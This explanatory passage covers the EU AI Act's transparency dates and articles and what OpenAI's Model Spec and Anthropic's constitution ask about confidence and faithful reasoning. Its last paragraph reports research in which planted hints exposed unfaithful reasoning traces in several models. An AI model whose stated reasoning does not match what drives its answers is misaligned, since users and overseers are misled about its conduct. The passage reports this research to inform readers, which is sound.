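Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 and most high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for regulated products. Later amendments may have changed the original dates. Article 50, which covers chatbots more generally, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, but does not require the AI to explain its answers.

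### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that train chatbots also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it could affect what a user does, and treat a confident wrong answer as worse than a hedged one. They also tell models to be open about how they arrived at a response. The Spec favors ordinary language for expressing uncertainty, so models should be understandable as well as accurate about themselves.

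Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It also says that Claude's reasoning before an answer may be exploratory but should reflect the true reasoning behind what Claude does. This demand for faithfulness is more explicit than anything in the AI Act's articles on transparency, oversight and explanations. The constitution also says that people's trust in AI should respond to whether that trust is warranted.

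Both documents describe developers' aims, and a model can fall short of those aims without anyone noticing. Researchers have used planted hints to expose unfaithful reasoning traces in models from several companies, including Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A user who reads a single trace has no planted hint to compare it with.
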